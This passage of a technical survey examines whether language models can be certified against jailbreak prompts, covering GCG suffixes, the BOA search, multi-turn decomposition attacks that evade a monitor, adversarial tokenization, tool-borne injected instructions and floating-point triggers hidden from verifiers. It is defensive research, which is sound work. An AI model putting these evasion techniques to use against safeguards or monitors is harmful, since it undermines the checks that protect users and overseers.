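| Falcon-7b | 7 billion | prefixes of up to 10 tokens | random targets reached | 46% | 100%, trivial | 54 points |
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 8 billion | 20-token suffixes | requests broken | 100% | 100%, trivial | 0 |
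| Llama 3 8B detector, random masking | 8 billion | 20-token suffixes | harmful requests missed | 20% | 100%, trivial | 80 points |
| Qwen3-8B and 32B, planted secrets | 8 and 32 billion | 4,096 fixed prompts | pairings that leak | 30 of 48 | 30 of 48 | 0 |

The gap is zero without a relaxation in two rows, one where the attack always succeeded and one where the auditors ran every prompt. Among systems with a real certificate against every suffix, erase-and-check also leaves no gap for harmful requests that its filter flags when no suffix is attached.

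### Weak attacks or loose bounds

On small networks, most of the evidence suggests that the gap comes from loose bounds. When Shi and colleagues added layers, the certified radius shrank sharply, but the distance to the nearest label-changing word stayed about the same. Salman and colleagues found that an exact solver certified many digit images that the best layer-by-layer relaxation could not. The bounds from compact proofs are also loose, but less severely. The cubic proof guarantees only that the error rate is at most 4.7%, while the true rate is 0.08%.

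Attacks can be weak on small networks too. When Huang and colleagues checked typos exhaustively, they found that the attack had overstated one classifier's robustness by about 49 points. Without that check, they would have attributed this part of the gap to the verifier.

We have strong evidence that attacks on language models are weak, but almost no evidence about how loose the bounds are, because the bounds are trivial. Researchers have nearly doubled success rates at the same suffix length by allocating the same budget differently. Correcting the tokenization was enough to break defences that had looked fairly robust. These gains don't prove that the next attack will do better, but they are a good reason not to treat a failed GCG run as an estimate of the true maximum.

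A better attack can close the gap between attacks and certificates only by finding an adversarial string, in which case no certificate exists. If the model is safe, even a perfect attack leaves the dual bound unchanged, so the bound itself must be lowered. Tighter layer bounds may not remove the whole gap, because no valid bound over the verifier's region can fall below the values that successful soft prompts reach within it.

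Researchers could measure both errors on a real chat model by starting with prefixes of one or two tokens, which are few enough to try in full and find the true maximum. They could then run GCG on the same domain to count how often it misses the best prefix, and run a verifier to see how far its bound lies above the maximum. The results might not carry over to 20 tokens, where the domain is vastly larger. But if a verifier's bound is already trivial for one token, it won't improve for a longer prefix, because the longer domain contains the shorter one.

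## What a certificate over short prompts would and would not guarantee

Suppose someone proves that no prefix of up to ten tokens makes a given model comply with a given harmful request. The proof would cover about 10⁵¹ strings. Its practical value depends on the definition of compliance, which prompts it leaves out and whether the deployed system runs the same computation as the model in the proof.

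### From one token to a whole answer

The easiest claim to state is about the answer's first token. To prove that the answer never starts with "Sure", a verifier only has to show that some other token, such as "I", always has a higher logit. The difference between two logits is a linear function of the model's final vector, so it suits bound propagation.

But harmful answers can open in other ways, even with a refusal. In an example from *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025), the prompt is a request for a Twitter thread "proving" that global warming is a hoax. The model's answer opens with "I can't create" but then provides a full sample of such a thread.

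A verifier could certify a complete refusal instead. Let $r_1, \dots, r_m$ be the tokens of one fixed refusal, including the marker that ends the answer. A model that always picks the most likely token will give this refusal if, for every prefix, each $r_t$ has the highest logit after the prefix, the request and $r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}$. Only the prefix varies in the text before each $r_t$, so the verifier doesn't have to track which tokens the model would generate. If the model samples and each $r_t$ has a probability of at least $1-\eta$ in that position, the chance of the full refusal is at least $(1-\eta)^m$. For $\eta = 0.001$ and $m = 24$, that is 97.6%. Refusals are short enough for this. Lin and colleagues measured averages of about 23 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 12 for the 70B version.

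The claim is too strict for most models, though. If a prefix asks for an answer in French, the model may still refuse but in different words, and the proof would then fail for a safe model.

### The jailbreak oracle problem

Lin and colleagues fix the prompt and search over answers. Their jailbreak oracle problem asks whether a model, under a given decoding rule, can produce an answer that a judge program marks as harmful and whose probability reaches a threshold. Since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, a fixed threshold would exclude nearly all long answers. They use

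$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon\, L_n ,$$

where $L_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of a sampled answer and the tester chooses $\varepsilon$.

The program BOA first samples ten answers. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible answers, always extending the partial answer with the best score. To score a partial answer, it generates several continuations and has a language model rate how fully they meet the request. It chooses the first 20 tokens uniformly at random from those permitted, because the most likely openings tend to be refusals.

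The table shows the share of 128 plain harmful requests for which each method found a harmful answer. BOA ran for up to ten minutes per request with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, and random sampling was allowed to process the same number of tokens.

| Model | Random sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
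| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found harmful answers to 31 requests, ran out of time on 89, and finished the search without finding one for only eight. Lin and colleagues call BOA "a falsification tool rather than a formal verifier".

Even a finished search proves less than the definition requires. BOA drops a partial answer once its probability is below the threshold for its current length, but the threshold falls as answers get longer. Suppose typical answers have a probability of 0.1 after five tokens and $10^{-10}$ after 100, which gives thresholds of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-14}$. A harmful answer might have a probability of $10^{-6}$ after five tokens and then continue almost deterministically. BOA would drop it at five tokens, even though its probability at 100 tokens would still be near $10^{-6}$, far above the threshold for that length.

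The results also depend on the decoding rule. By default, Llama 3.1 8B samples from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. When it sampled from a fixed number of tokens instead (5, 10 or 20), BOA's success rate rose from 24% to over 90%. Lin and colleagues also tested prompts that GCG had already optimised. Of these, 25% worked when the model gave its most likely answer, but BOA found harmful answers to 39%. A certificate proved for the most likely answer therefore doesn't carry over to a service that samples.

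### Every answer to every prefix

If the model samples, the certificate has to bound

$$\max_{p \in D_k} \; \sum_{r \text{ harmful}} \Pr(r \mid p) .$$

The total probability of all harmful answers matters because many unlikely answers can add up. A million harmful answers with a probability of $10^{-7}$ each have a total probability of 10%, yet a search for single answers with a probability above $10^{-6}$ would find none of them. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls this total, for one prompt and a limited answer length, the prompt's harmful reachability. Two models can refuse the same prompt in a test and still differ greatly in harmful reachability.

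For a single prompt, *BEAVER* computes sound bounds on the sum. On one GPU, it handled 300 prompts with answers of up to 32 tokens in under 25 minutes, or about five seconds each. At that rate, covering every one-token prefix of one request would take about a week, and every two-token prefix about 2,600 years. Some prompts would also stay undecided. When checking whether Qwen3-4B gives a toxic answer more than 10% of the time, *BEAVER* settled 196 of 300 prompts.

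Exact bounds on the sum may not be necessary. Feng and Stiller show that if the highest probability of harm is known not to be close to the permitted limit, sampling is enough to check a suspicious prompt. Searching over prompts is still hard.

### Rewording the request

The certificate fixes the wording of the request, but an attacker can change it. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested how much this matters for defences that filter or alter the input. It ran 100 jailbreak prompts, taken from more than 40 public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts are fluent text, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, with no gibberish suffix. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so the table shows the other two separately.

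| Defence | Attack success, six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| Random character changes and a vote (SmoothLLM) | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
| Masking, reconstruction and a vote | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Paraphrasing and a vote | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Filter for improbable text | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that changing a few characters of a suffix breaks the attack, and erase-and-check's assumes that deleting some suffix leaves a request the filter recognises. Both theorems are valid, but role-play prompts don't meet their conditions because the harmful request is spread through the whole text. Erasing up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens gave the same success rate of 13.16%.

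The small differences in the table are unreliable. Erase-and-check, as its developers define it, can only add refusals, yet DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11% under it. That rise must come from chance, the judge or the way the audit ran the defence, so the 14-point rise for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM may not be real either. But none of the defences brought Granite's rate close to zero, as one that worked on these prompts would have.

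Certifying every complete prompt of up to ten tokens, with no fixed request, would avoid the problem of rewording. The number of strings is the same, but the claim is much stronger, because the model would have to respond safely to every short harmful question in every wording.

### Longer prompts, several turns and outside text

A certificate for ten tokens doesn't cover an eleventh, and the audit's prompts averaged about 400 tokens.

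In a conversation, everything before the harmful request acts as a prefix, including the model's own replies. *Breaking the Assumptions* also ran 6,000 four-turn conversations that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, and 42.1% ended in a harmful answer. For DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all the single-turn prompts, the rate was 75.7%.

A monitor checked these conversations using a stopping rule that provably detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The theorem assumes that evidence of harm tends to build up once an attack begins, but each turn in these conversations looked harmless. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful attacks and in 15.1% of the other conversations. The audit didn't run the same conversations without the monitor, so it can't show whether the monitor helped.

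Models that use tools also read web pages, emails and files. An attacker who controls one of these can put instructions in it, and the user's own request may be harmless. A certificate about prefixes added to a harmful request doesn't cover this case.

For a certificate to keep applying, even text that no attacker controls has to stay the same. Some chat templates insert the current date, so a proof for one day's prompt would not cover the next day's unless the domain included both dates.

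### Whether the deployed system matches the proof

Most verifiers prove claims about exact real numbers, but computers round after every operation, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, working from left to right, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built such sums into a digit classifier as hidden triggers. Running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, one version was 98.11% accurate on batches of ten images but only 0.11% accurate on single images. They tested eight verifiers, including the β-CROWN method that α,β-CROWN uses. All eight missed the trigger that responds to numerical precision and the hardest of the three that respond to the order of operations.

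These networks are malicious by design. For an honestly trained model, the certificate still holds if its margin is larger than the largest possible rounding error, but someone must also prove a bound on that error. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is sound for a deterministic system if it uses the system's order of operations, precision and rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests quantised networks as another solution, since they can avoid floating-point arithmetic.

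Many services can give different answers to the same prompt even when they always choose the likeliest token. The main reason, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (quoted by Simon Willison), is that the load on the server varies, which changes how many requests it processes together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the graphics processors also change the answers.

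Such changes rarely affect refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, reviewed 63 apparent changes in three small models by hand and found that 17 were genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the automatically measured rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. These rates are small for an average but not for a claim about every prompt, and batching changed one verdict in Feng and Stiller's complete checks. A practical remedy is to use software whose results don't depend on the batch. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspected cases, none changed again with such software, while 22 did with standard software.

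Tokenisation can also make the prompts a proof covers differ from those an attacker can send. A proof about token sequences covers some that a user cannot produce by sending text, because a tokeniser always splits the same text in the same way. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) notes that Llama 3 splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" would also spell it, and finds that safety behaviour can differ between splits of the same text. If an attacker can submit tokens directly, the proof must also cover other splits of the request, and *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that their number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

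If users can only send text, the verifier can discard every sequence that the tokenizer never produces. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) gives an efficient token-by-token test for this, so branch and bound could use it to remove branches. The tokenizer may still merge the last letters of the prefix with the first letters of the request. A line break between them should prevent this, since tokens of this type don't cross whitespace.

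### What a short certificate is good for

Despite these gaps, a certificate would rule out every attack program, present or future, that searches for prefixes of up to ten tokens, whatever its method or compute budget. This would matter most against attackers who lack the model's weights, since they benefit from short strings that transfer well. Attackers who have the weights can search for longer strings, which are easy to find for undefended chat models.

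The case for a certificate is stronger for a small classifier that guards a larger model. If the classifier provably flags a request no matter which short prefix is added, the system refuses it, whatever the larger model would have answered. There is no need to bound logits over a whole answer or define a harmful answer. Erase-and-check already gives this guarantee, but a classifier with a dual bound would run only once per prompt and cause no extra refusals. It would have to be far more robust than the DistilBERT filter was on its own, and would probably have to be trained with verification in mind.

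With certificates, developers could also measure progress by reporting, for each request, the longest prefix length for which they have a proof. Later attacks can't overturn that result, whereas attack success rates can change with a better search. BOA, for example, raised the success rate of existing GCG prompts just by searching more answers. Like the certified rates of filters, the proven length needs a false-refusal rate beside it. It can also increase because the verifier improved rather than the model.

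A failed proof is also useful, because branch and bound ends with a list of the parts of the domain it couldn't settle, and red teams can search those first. If they find an adversarial string, the model needs fixing. If a part is small enough to check in full and contains no adversarial string, the bound is too loose there, and the verifier's developers know which tokens to study.

A developer can also design a product so that the domain covers everything a user can enter. Suppose a shop's assistant takes a product name of at most ten tokens, puts it into a fixed template and answers once. If the template contains no other outside text and the server runs the computation that the proof describes, a certificate over every input the field accepts covers every attack through that field. An open-ended chatbot can't impose such a limit, and most of the prompts in the audit would fall outside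 a ten-token domain.
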